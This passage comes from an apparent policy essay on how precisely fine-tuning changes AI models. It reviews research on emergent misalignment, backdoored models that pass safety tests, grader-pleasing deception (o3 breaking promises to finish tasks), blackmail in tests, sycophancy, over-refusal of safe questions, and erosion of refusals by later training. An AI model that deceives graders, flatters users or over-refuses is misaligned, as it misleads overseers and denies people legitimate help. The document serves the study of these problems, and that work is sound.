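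People outside the developer's team should write the later tasks and keep them secret until training ends. Claude Sonnet 4.5's good record on blackmail shows what can happen otherwise. These outside testers should also report the worst results along with the averages, because fair answers to other people don't help a voter who gets a slanted one.

Some of the tasks should come from real users, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and invented questions are often easy to recognise. OpenAI has partly dealt with this by using data from real traffic in 16 of its 53 evaluations. The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 14 of those 16, but by an average of only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9.1 across the full set.

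## What else changes when a model is fine-tuned

Ohm admits that fine-tuning is not yet surgical. The main reason is that a language model has no separate part for manners, medicine or politics. Every token of every answer passes through the same matrices, so training that changes a model's answers about ibuprofen also changes some of the numbers used to generate poems and code.

The effect on another answer depends on how the two answers use the weights they share. Write $L_a$ for the loss on a training example and $L_b$ for the loss on an answer that is not in the training data. A small training step with learning rate η changes the second loss by about

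$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_a \cdot \nabla L_b$$

Each ∇ lists how quickly that loss would rise as each weight increased. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In a model with only two weights, the lists might be (3, 1) and (2, −1). Their product is 5, so a step with η = 0.01 lowers the second loss by 0.05 and raises the probability of an answer that nobody trained the model on. If the second list were (1, −3), the product would be zero and that answer would stay about as likely as before. A real model has billions of weights and endless possible answers. Many side effects will be too small to matter, but a developer cannot check them all, and some large ones link subjects that people would not expect to be related.

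### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer. Every answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The fine-tuned model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example.

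The original experiment had two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class on security. Neither dataset made the model misbehave broadly. Insecure code had that effect only when the assistant seemed to be covertly giving it to users who didn't want it.

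How often the model misbehaved depended on the questions it was asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it misbehaved 20% of the time on eight questions that the original researchers had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Other kinds of bad training data can have the same effect as insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, one copy told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit cash. Training on correct advice in the same subjects had no such effect. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and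 developers are more likely to miss them. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect in a reasoning model, although a reward score carries far less information than a written example.

### Learned characters or closeness to the data

The leading explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and fine-tuning changes which of them it plays. A malicious programmer is more likely than a careful one to hide a flaw in someone's code, so training on hidden flaws strengthens the malicious character, including its opinions about Nazis. When a teacher asks for flawed code, the assistant has an innocent reason to write it, which would explain the result of the second control.

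Wang and colleagues found support for this inside GPT-4o. They split its internal activity into about 2.1 million features, looked for those that had become more active after the bad training, and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening them. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in fine-tuned copies. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Different bad datasets also seem to affect some of the same parts of a model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the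 components that move information between tokens, by their connection with misbehaviour. Three of the top five were in the same places in every fine-tuned model.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training prompts. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and bad behaviour was −0.73, where −1 would mean that a closer prompt always got a worse answer. Models that had only been told to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Changing only the format, by rewriting medical advice as computer code or code as advice, cut the effect by about half on average.

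The disagreement affects which questions a tester should ask. If fine-tuning strengthens a general character, almost any probing question might expose it. If the damage fades as questions become less like the training data, the tester needs questions that resemble that data, and an outsider who has not seen it may never ask them.

Dubiński and colleagues showed that an ordinary test can miss misaligned behaviour entirely. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip. The table shows this and other cases in which the misbehaviour appeared mostly with a cue from the training data.

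| Training | Cue in the test | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | An instruction to answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | The same | Near 0% | 0.41% |
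| GPT-4.1: insecure code that users requested for teaching | A note that the answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The last row shows that the teaching control did not entirely remove the effect, at least in GPT-4.1. These results fit a compromise between the two explanations, in which a model learns both a bad character and when to adopt it.

However, emergent misalignment is far from inevitable. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of 12 open-weight models on insecure code twice, and only two models became misaligned both times. Those two each had more than 200 billion weights, so the risk may be greatest in the large models that companies most want to use. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found that, after training on insecure code, alignment scores fell in models from four families, including Qwen models with 235 billion and 397 billion weights.

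Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before they began to misbehave elsewhere. In the seven training runs where this wider misbehaviour was clear, stopping in time avoided it and kept 93% of the intended skill on average, though only 75% in the worst case. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule but found no strong run whose model behaved better in general while fitting the narrow data equally well. Both results could be right, because a developer may be able to make most of a narrow change safely, with the side effects appearing as training adds the last few percent.

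### Deleting the responsible examples

If fine-tuning has taught a model something unwanted, deleting the examples responsible and training again often does not work, though a court might well think of this remedy first. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* investigated the reasons in June 2026. SFT is short for supervised fine-tuning.

The researchers studied three odd traits of Gemini 3 Flash. It sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, resorted to blackmail in a contrived test, and expressed distress when told repeatedly that it was wrong. Olmo 3, an openly documented model, did not have these traits after its fine-tuning. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and prepared several sets of answers to them. One set was Olmo's original answers, which other models had written, and another came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then fine-tuned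 copies of the Gemini 3 Flash base model on each set.

The copy trained on Gemini's answers kept the blackmail and the confusion about dates, but the copy trained on Olmo's did not. The prompts and the base model were the same, so these two traits must have come from the answers. Distress, however, fell when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts, and it made little difference which model had written the answers.

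Next, the researchers picked out the prompts relevant to each behaviour. For date confusion, these were the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, these were the 540 where either model role-played. The researchers replaced or deleted only those examples and trained again.

| Training data | Result for the trait |
|---|---|
| Gemini's answers throughout | Present |
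| Gemini's answers, with the small set replaced by Olmo's | Gone |
| Gemini's answers, with the small set deleted | Almost unchanged |
| Olmo's answers throughout | Absent |
| Olmo's answers, with the small set replaced by Gemini's | Present |

The small set was therefore enough to cause the trait, yet deleting it barely helped. After the deletion, the model still learns how to behave from the remaining answers, which all came from Gemini. These may contain traces of the trait too mild for a filter to detect, or imply a character that would have the trait. Google DeepMind considered seven explanations and could not settle on one. Replacing examples works better than deleting them because it shows the model something else to do. Blackmail was especially easy to pass on. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts, most of them presumably unrelated to blackmail, increased it.

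In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee found the same problem with more ordinary habits. They fine-tuned a version of Olmo 3 on about 25,000 examples, used several methods to identify the examples most responsible for each of seven behaviours, and removed the top 10% or 25%. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", but removing the 10% that seemed most responsible did not make the model use it less. The exception was refusal, which filtering did reduce.

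Their results also complicate Chau's claim that developers can easily correct political slant. A copy trained only on programming problems still developed the liberal lean that Rosser and Lee were trying to remove, even though its fine-tuning data contained no political examples to delete. They suspect that the model had already learned during mid-training what an AI assistant sounds like, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations brought out all the habits that go with it, including the political lean. Their training run was small, though, and a full-scale one might teach more of these habits directly.

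Filtering can work when the bad data are clearly different from the rest. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, and 18.7% of its answers showed emergent misalignment. A language model then read every example and flagged 6,000 for removal, nearly all of them bad advice. After retraining without the flagged examples, the rate was zero. A developer who accidentally buys a bad dataset can therefore remove it with some confidence. Filtering is much harder when a bad habit is spread across thousands of otherwise good answers.

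### Side effects that reached the public

These experiments used deliberately bad data or simplified training, but a serious side effect also appeared in April 2025 when OpenAI tried to improve ChatGPT. An update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, agree with their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One was an extra score in reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer to hear that they are right, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

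OpenAI's standard tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery in its launch process and went ahead. The user trial was poorly suited to detecting flattery because it measured what users liked.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The complete fix was to return to the old weights, because another round of fine-tuning would have taken longer and might have caused new problems.

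A reward can also change a model's behaviour outside the setting it was meant for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to the "Nerdy" personality that users could select in ChatGPT. The reward for that personality tended to favour answers that mentioned these creatures. OpenAI applied it only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as the mentions became more common with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. Later training may have spread the habit further by reusing the model's own answers as examples. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the mentions.

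Mentions of goblins are easy to count, but OpenAI still needed months to find their cause. A slight increase in deference to authority, for example, would be harder to notice and much harder to trace.

### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning can undermine testing by teaching a model to give the answers it expects a grader to reward. When the grader rewards honesty, this model behaves just like one that is honest because its developers want honesty, so testing can distinguish the two only when the grader rewards something else.

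Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and similar behaviour, worked with OpenAI to separate them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

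Copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if they had learned that it rewards honesty. For copies of an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In a separate experiment, training an open-weight model to cheat on tests made it more than twice as sensitive to what it had learned about graders.

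The o3 versions had received no safety training, so these figures do not describe the model customers used. The trend was also clearer on some tests than on others. Even so, the result is a reason for developers to be less confident in a model they have trained until it passes a test. If a company fine-tunes a model against a regulator's published test, the model might learn the intended behaviour or only how to pass that test.

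### Refusing only part of a topic

There is good evidence that Ohm's cycle of testing and further fine-tuning can help with emergent misalignment, a known side effect. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress it on their tests. Some side effects are welcome. For example, OpenAI's training on health conversations also reduced cheating in programming.

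Repairs need careful testing too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) first found that 40 good examples quickly realigned a model trained on risky financial advice and seemed to protect it from further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

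The best test of fine-tuning's precision is a rule that allows some requests on a topic and forbids others. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues tried to make Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. Training it on refusals alone raised its refusal rate from 9% to 85% on manipulative requests, but also from 2% to 74% on 250 safe test questions, most of them not about politics. Bianchi and colleagues had seen the same kind of over-refusal in LLaMA models.

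The researchers then wrote pairs of requests on the same subject, one harmful and one harmless. A pair might consist of a request for misleading messages aimed at undecided voters and a question about how undecided voters choose. They trained the model to refuse the harmful requests and penalised it if its answers to the harmless ones drifted from those it would have given before.

In a separate comparison, adding about 5,000 of the harmless requests reduced wrongful refusals on new pairs from 33% to 4%, but it also reduced refusals of the harmful requests from 92% to 88%. The test had 1,539 requests of each kind, so the model wrongly refused about 443 fewer harmless requests and did not refuse 64 more harmful ones. Most companies would probably accept that trade-off for requests about political messages, but not for requests about weapons.

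This is encouraging for Ohm, because the side effect shrank once the researchers had described, measured and trained against it. However, the evidence comes from one topic and mostly one small model, and other language models judged the answers. The method also requires someone to decide which answers are acceptable. A school's civics tutor and a campaign's writing assistant would need different training pairs, so a developer could not write one set for every customer.

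### What to expect from a narrow order

A judge who ordered more fine-tuning in the surgeon's case could reasonably expect the false accusation to become much rarer. The company should train on corrected answers as well as removing the false ones, since the model may otherwise make up another answer. It should also include questions about other surgeons, real malpractice cases and true facts about her career, so the model doesn't learn to avoid the whole subject.

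To find out what else the order changed, the company could train a second copy on the same update without the surgeon examples. Any differences between the copies would then come from the order or from random variation between training runs. Testers should put some of their questions in the same form as the training examples, because of what happened with the fishing trip.

No such test could prove that nothing else had changed. If a side effect appears in 1% of answers on some subject, 300 questions on that subject give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Covering 1,000 subjects would take 300,000 questions. Another model could ask and mark them cheaply, but someone would still have to think of the subjects. OpenAI's launch tests, for example, had not included one for flattery.

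The judge could also require the company to keep the previous version ready in case the new one turned out worse. For a hosted service, that would limit the damage from a bad repair to days, but it would do little for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

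## Whether the changes last when a model is trained again

Later training can undo a change made to a model's weights. If a few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, a similar number might teach it to comply. This may be deliberate, or it may be a side effect of training the model for another purpose, such as writing better code.

### The 2023 finding

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested both possibilities on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Both companies had trained these models extensively for safety. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, was enough to make it answer nearly any harmful request.

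The researchers also fine-tuned the models on popular, harmless datasets, including Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for the Llama model. Higher learning rates and smaller batches of examples generally weakened the models' safety more, so customers who choose these settings carelessly would probably lose more of it.

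Several of the researchers then wrote a policy brief for Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). It advises policymakers to worry less about whether a model is open or closed, because letting customers fine-tune a closed model brings its risks closer to those of an open one.

### Why safety training might be fragile

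One explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the base model, which had no safety training, begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who start this way rarely go on to help, so safety training may only have had to make such openings likely.

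To see where safety training had changed the model, the researchers took harmful requests *x* with harmful answers *y* and compared the two models' predictions at each position *k*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\right)$$

The measure of drift that developers use as a penalty in reinforcement learning, applied to one token at a time, showed a much larger difference between the safety-trained model and the base model over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would.

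Standard training does little to prevent this. People don't naturally write examples in which an assistant starts helping with a crime and then stops. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses immediately almost never produces a partly harmful answer that the reward model could penalise. When the researchers fine-tuned the Llama model on harmful examples, its predictions for the first few tokens again changed most, and the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after only six updates to the weights.

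If shallowness is the problem, deeper training should help. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in ordered stages that suppressed unsafe tokens over a whole answer about three times as strongly as standard preference training. The resulting models were better at resisting users who supply the opening words of the answer themselves. Further training is a different threat. Qi and colleagues reduced the damage it does by limiting how far it could shift the first few tokens, but this only works if whoever does the later training agrees to the limit.

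Another possibility is that refusing depends on a small part of the model, which later training easily disturbs. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, identified about 3% of the weights in Llama 2 chat models that mattered much more for refusing than for general tasks. With these weights removed, the models went from refusing every harmful request in the test to complying with more than 90%, and kept most of their general ability. But freezing the weights during later fine-tuning protected the models only against small changes, apparently because training could still undo the refusals by changing other weights.

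Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a separate safety region in five small Llama and Qwen models and found none. They identified the directions in which safety training had moved the weights most. Later changes in those directions had an unusually strong effect, whether the new data taught mathematics or harmful answers. When they removed these directions from an update trained on both kinds of data, the model became less harmful but also worse at mathematics. Both papers could be right, since some weights can be essential for refusing without being the only place where later training does harm. Either way, a developer can't keep a model safe just by freezing part of it and letting customers train the rest.

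Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a more general theory. They argue that fine-tuned models are elastic and tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. If *D_p* is the pretraining data, *D_a* is the safety data, and Δ is how much worse the model fits each of them after further training, the theory predicts roughly that

$$|D_p|\,\Delta_p \approx |D_a|\,\Delta_a$$

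If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger, the model's fit to the safety data should worsen 10,000 times as much.

Researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples were safer at first, but they became unsafe faster and ended up less safe than the others. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews, so the pattern isn't confined to safety. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

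However, this only partly supports the theory. The later examples taught the opposite of the earlier ones, so the models may have been learning something new rather than returning to their pretrained behaviour. A better test would train them on later data unrelated to safety and check whether they moved towards their pretrained behaviour in particular.

### How much safety is lost

Newer models still have the problem, but its severity varies widely. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) trained four small open-weight models for one pass over harmless data, using LoRA adapters. The table shows the change in average refusal rate across seven tests, in percentage points.

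| Model | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

Training on code almost eliminated one model's refusals but did not affect another's. The measured refusal rate depended nearly as much on the test as on the model. After medical training, the larger Llama model refused 79.5% of the requests in one test and 22.1% in another, so a company and a regulator that relied on different tests might disagree about whether to allow its release.

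In June 2026, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council showed that whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less safe can depend on how safety is measured. For *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, they fine-tuned four models on harmless tasks and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions from several benchmarks. After training on school mathematics, one Llama model looked safer than before on one benchmark and less safe on another.

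The models generally became less safe in the first one or two training passes and then recovered, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Many customers would keep the version that does best at their task, which was usually the one from the last pass. A study that stops after one pass may therefore report more damage than those customers would see.

The two evaluators also disagreed. One judged whether the model had complied with a request, and the other whether the answer was harmful. If a model answers a question about a dangerous subject with a warning and some general information, the first might count this as a failure and the second as a success. In the smallest model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions.

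Some apparent losses of safety were scoring errors. A Qwen model gave harmful answers to 27.0% of the unsafe questions before fine-tuning. Training on mathematics reduced this to 8.5%, but training on multiple-choice science questions seemed to raise it to 48.7%. The science training had taught models to reply with a single letter, and one Qwen model answered requests for dangerous help with little more than "C". The automatic evaluator, whose own training had probably included nothing like this, marked many of these replies as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always checking whether the text still makes sense before interpreting a safety score.

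General tests can also miss a real loss. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests fell by only four percentage points. But in a test of fair lending, the share of answers that cited traits such as sex or religion rose from 67% to 96%. Because the rate was already high before fine-tuning, a bank would have needed its own fair-lending test from the start.

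### Why refusals fail after harmless training

When a model refuses less after harmless training, it may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but answer anyway. Work by Guo, Chen and colleagues (September 2026) supports this explanation over the alternative, that the model no longer distinguishes the two. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, they argue that harmless training leaves the model's knowledge of harm in place but disrupts the later step that turns this knowledge into a refusal.

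Fine-tuning all the weights of a Llama model and a Qwen model on 100 Alpaca examples, repeated five times, raised the Llama model's rate of unsafe answers from 6.2% to 75.4% and the Qwen model's from 7.3% to 63.6%. Extra safety training beforehand, on 10,000 examples, reduced the Llama model's final rate only to 59.6%. Choosing the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety training also helped, but the rate still reached 52.7%. These results are discouraging for proposals such as *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which treats examples far from the model's existing answers as the main danger.

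Only ten safety examples were needed to bring the rate of unsafe answers back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and only 50 after training on 5,000. Starting the answer with a fixed phrase like "I'm sorry" also reduced unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with the most safety training. Such a phrase contains no information about which requests are dangerous, so the model must still have had that information.

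Guo and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's last layers. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the final layer's output determines the next word almost directly, so copying it would transfer nearly any difference between two models.

Fine-tuning also lowered the Llama model's score on a general knowledge test, from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, where guessing would score 25%. Nobody would deploy the model trained on 5,000 examples, and its safety score may partly reflect garbled text. The Qwen model is better evidence because it lost most of its refusals after 100 examples but fewer than five percentage points on the knowledge test.

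In November, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea much more widely in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained linear probes, the low-compute tests of internal activity that Anthropic uses in its filters, to recognise harmful requests in eight models. They then applied the probes, unchanged, to 138 versions of those models that had been fine-tuned on harmless data.

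In 84 of these 138 versions, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points. At the end of the user's request, the probes still separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in all 138, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. Just before the answer began, however, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others.

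This broadly agrees with the September result, although in five of the eight models the change was visible by halfway through the layers, not only in the last ones. The probes were less accurate on requests from other sources, and they can detect that the information is present but not whether the model uses it. Cao and colleagues suggest reporting a probe's result next to the refusal rate, which would help a developer decide whether to teach the distinction again or just reconnect it to refusing.

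### Who does the later training

How much this fragility matters depends on who can train the model. If the developer keeps the weights and does all the training, the main danger is that it will undo a change by accident. A company that fine-tunes its chatbot to stop defaming a surgeon might undo the fix three months later while training the chatbot to write better code. The company can test for this after every update and restore the fix with a few examples. Some behaviour may also last better than refusals do, as OpenAI's training on beneficial traits suggests. A court order would therefore need to cover later versions of the model, but fragility is not a serious objection to Ohm's argument when the developer controls the training.

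When customers fine-tune a model through the developer's service, the developer does not choose the data, but it can inspect the examples, add safety examples, and test the result before the customer uses it. None of these measures is sufficient alone. The developer won't find anything wrong by inspecting a harmless dataset, though training on one can still make a model less safe. In the 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues added 250 to 1,000 safety examples to the Alpaca data, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of very harmful answers fell from 31.8% to about 20%, still far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Repairing the model afterwards, as in the September work, might do better. Qi and colleagues also showed that someone can deliberately train a model to pass a standard safety test but misbehave under conditions the tester doesn't know about.

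Stanford HAI is right that a fine-tuning service leaves a closed model's safety training vulnerable, but the developer can still put filters around the customer's model, watch how people use it and close the account.

Open-weight models have no such backup, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes, so the safeguards in their weights have to withstand deliberate removal. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reported a training method that withstood the attacks tested in the paper. But Seth and colleagues found that the method was barely better than no defence against ordinary, harmless fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data had longer-lasting effects than adding safeguards by fine-tuning.

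Many people who weaken an open-weight model's refusals will do so by accident. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organisations download models that others have already fine-tuned, and may use them without repeating the original safety training. For example, a clinic might take a Meta model that a stranger had fine-tuned on code and train it again on its own medical examples. If each round weakened the refusals a little, the losses could add up without anyone intending to remove them.

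For the clinic, a separate filter could last longer than trained-in caution, because fine-tuning the main model does not change the filter. This reverses part of Ohm's case against filters, that people can easily remove them. Chau's rule has a bigger problem because it applies at the end of fine-tuning, and people can always fine-tune an open-weight model again.

### What would show that a change lasts

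A good test would start with two copies of a model, only one of which has been trained in the desired behaviour. Testers would give both copies the same further training and measure how much of the difference survived. If *s* is the score for the behaviour and *n* is the number of later examples, the share that remains is

$$R(n) = \frac{s_{\text{trained}}(n) - s_{\text{control}}(n)}{s_{\text{trained}}(0) - s_{\text{control}}(0)}$$

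Suppose the trained copy refuses 90% of dangerous requests and the control refuses 20%. After both are trained on 1,000 customer-service conversations, the figures are 60% and 25%. The gap has shrunk from 70 percentage points to 35, so half of the effect remains. The control is needed because later training can make any model more or less cautious, whether or not it has had safety training.

The later training should resemble what customers do. It should cover several subjects and amounts of data, use both adapters and full fine-tuning, and stop when the model does best at its new task. Testers should repeat each run, because Cao and colleagues found that runs identical except for their random starting point could differ by as much as 26 percentage points in harmful compliance. They should use more than one benchmark and evaluator, and have people read a sample of the answers to catch broken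 text. The test should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would appear to have kept its safety training perfectly.

For an open-weight model, independent experts should also deliberately try to remove the behaviour, using stated amounts of data, time and computing. The results would show how much of each it takes to remove the safeguard. The same approach would work for image models, where later training can bring back subjects that a developer has erased.

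## Fine-tuning image and video models

Ohm intends his argument to cover image models as well as chatbots. But unlike a chatbot, a diffusion model on its own cannot refuse a request to copy an artist's style. It turns any text it receives into a picture, so a developer who wants to prevent certain pictures has to change what the model generates.

### Erasing an artist's style

Concept erasure is the main way to control image and video models by fine-tuning. It trains a model to stop producing a named subject, style or kind of content. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called Erased Stable Diffusion, which needs the name of the concept but no pictures of it.

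Suppose a developer wants to erase the style of Van Gogh. Stable Diffusion can estimate the noise in an unfinished picture either with a prompt or without one, and the difference between the two estimates shows which way the prompt pulls the picture. The training reverses that pull:

1. The developer makes two copies of the model and freezes one of them.
2. The other copy begins a picture from the prompt "Van Gogh" and stops partway.
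3. The frozen copy estimates the noise in the unfinished picture twice, once with the name and once with no text.
4. The software takes the no-text estimate and moves it in the opposite direction from the pull of the name. The result is the target.
5. The software adjusts the weights of the unfrozen copy so that its own estimate, given the name, comes closer to the target.

In symbols, the training aims for

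$$\hat\varepsilon_\theta(x_k, c) \leftarrow \hat\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(x_k) - \eta\left[\hat\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(x_k, c) - \hat\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(x_k)\right]$$

where $\hat\varepsilon$ is an estimate of the noise, $x_k$ is the unfinished picture at noise level *k*, *c* is the name, θ* is the frozen weights, θ is the weights in training, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Each estimate is a long list of numbers. If one of those numbers is 0.3 without the name and 0.5 with it, the name adds 0.2, and with η = 1 the target is 0.1. After 1,000 small adjustments, typing "Van Gogh" steers the model away from Van Gogh.

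Gandikota and colleagues tested whether people could still see an erased style, using four living or recent artists and one manga series that Stable Diffusion was known to imitate. They showed 13 people five real works by an artist and one other picture, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the same artist had made that picture.

| Further picture | Average rating |
|---|---|
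| Real work by the same artist | 3.85 |
| Real work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| Stable Diffusion's imitation | 3.21 |
| The same prompts with a negative prompt | 2.22 |
| The same prompts with Safe Latent Diffusion | 2.00 |
| The same prompts after erasure | 1.12 |

A negative prompt lists what the image should not contain, and Safe Latent Diffusion steers the model away from a concept during generation. Neither method changes the model's weights. In a small study, fine-tuning removed much more of the artist's style than either method, and raters also found that it did much less harm to the styles of other artists.

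### What happens to neighbouring subjects

The side effects depend on which weights the developer changes. Some of the weights in Stable Diffusion connect the picture to the words of the prompt. When Gandikota and colleagues changed only those, Van Gogh's style disappeared when a prompt named him, and other painters' styles were mostly unaffected. When they changed the remaining weights instead, features of his style disappeared from pictures in many other styles. They wanted this wider effect when removing nudity, because a prompt can produce a nude picture without mentioning nudity.

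Erasing whole classes of object did more damage. The researchers made ten models, each with one object erased, and used each model to generate 500 pictures of every object. The table shows how often an image classifier recognised the object in the picture.

| Erased object | Erased object: before | After | Other nine objects: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6% | 0.4% | 75.8% | 49.4% |
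| Garbage truck | 85.4% | 10.4% | 77.4% | 51.5% |
| Church | 73.8% | 54.2% | 78.7% | 71.6% |
| Average of all ten | 78.2% | 12.6% | 78.2% | 63.2% |

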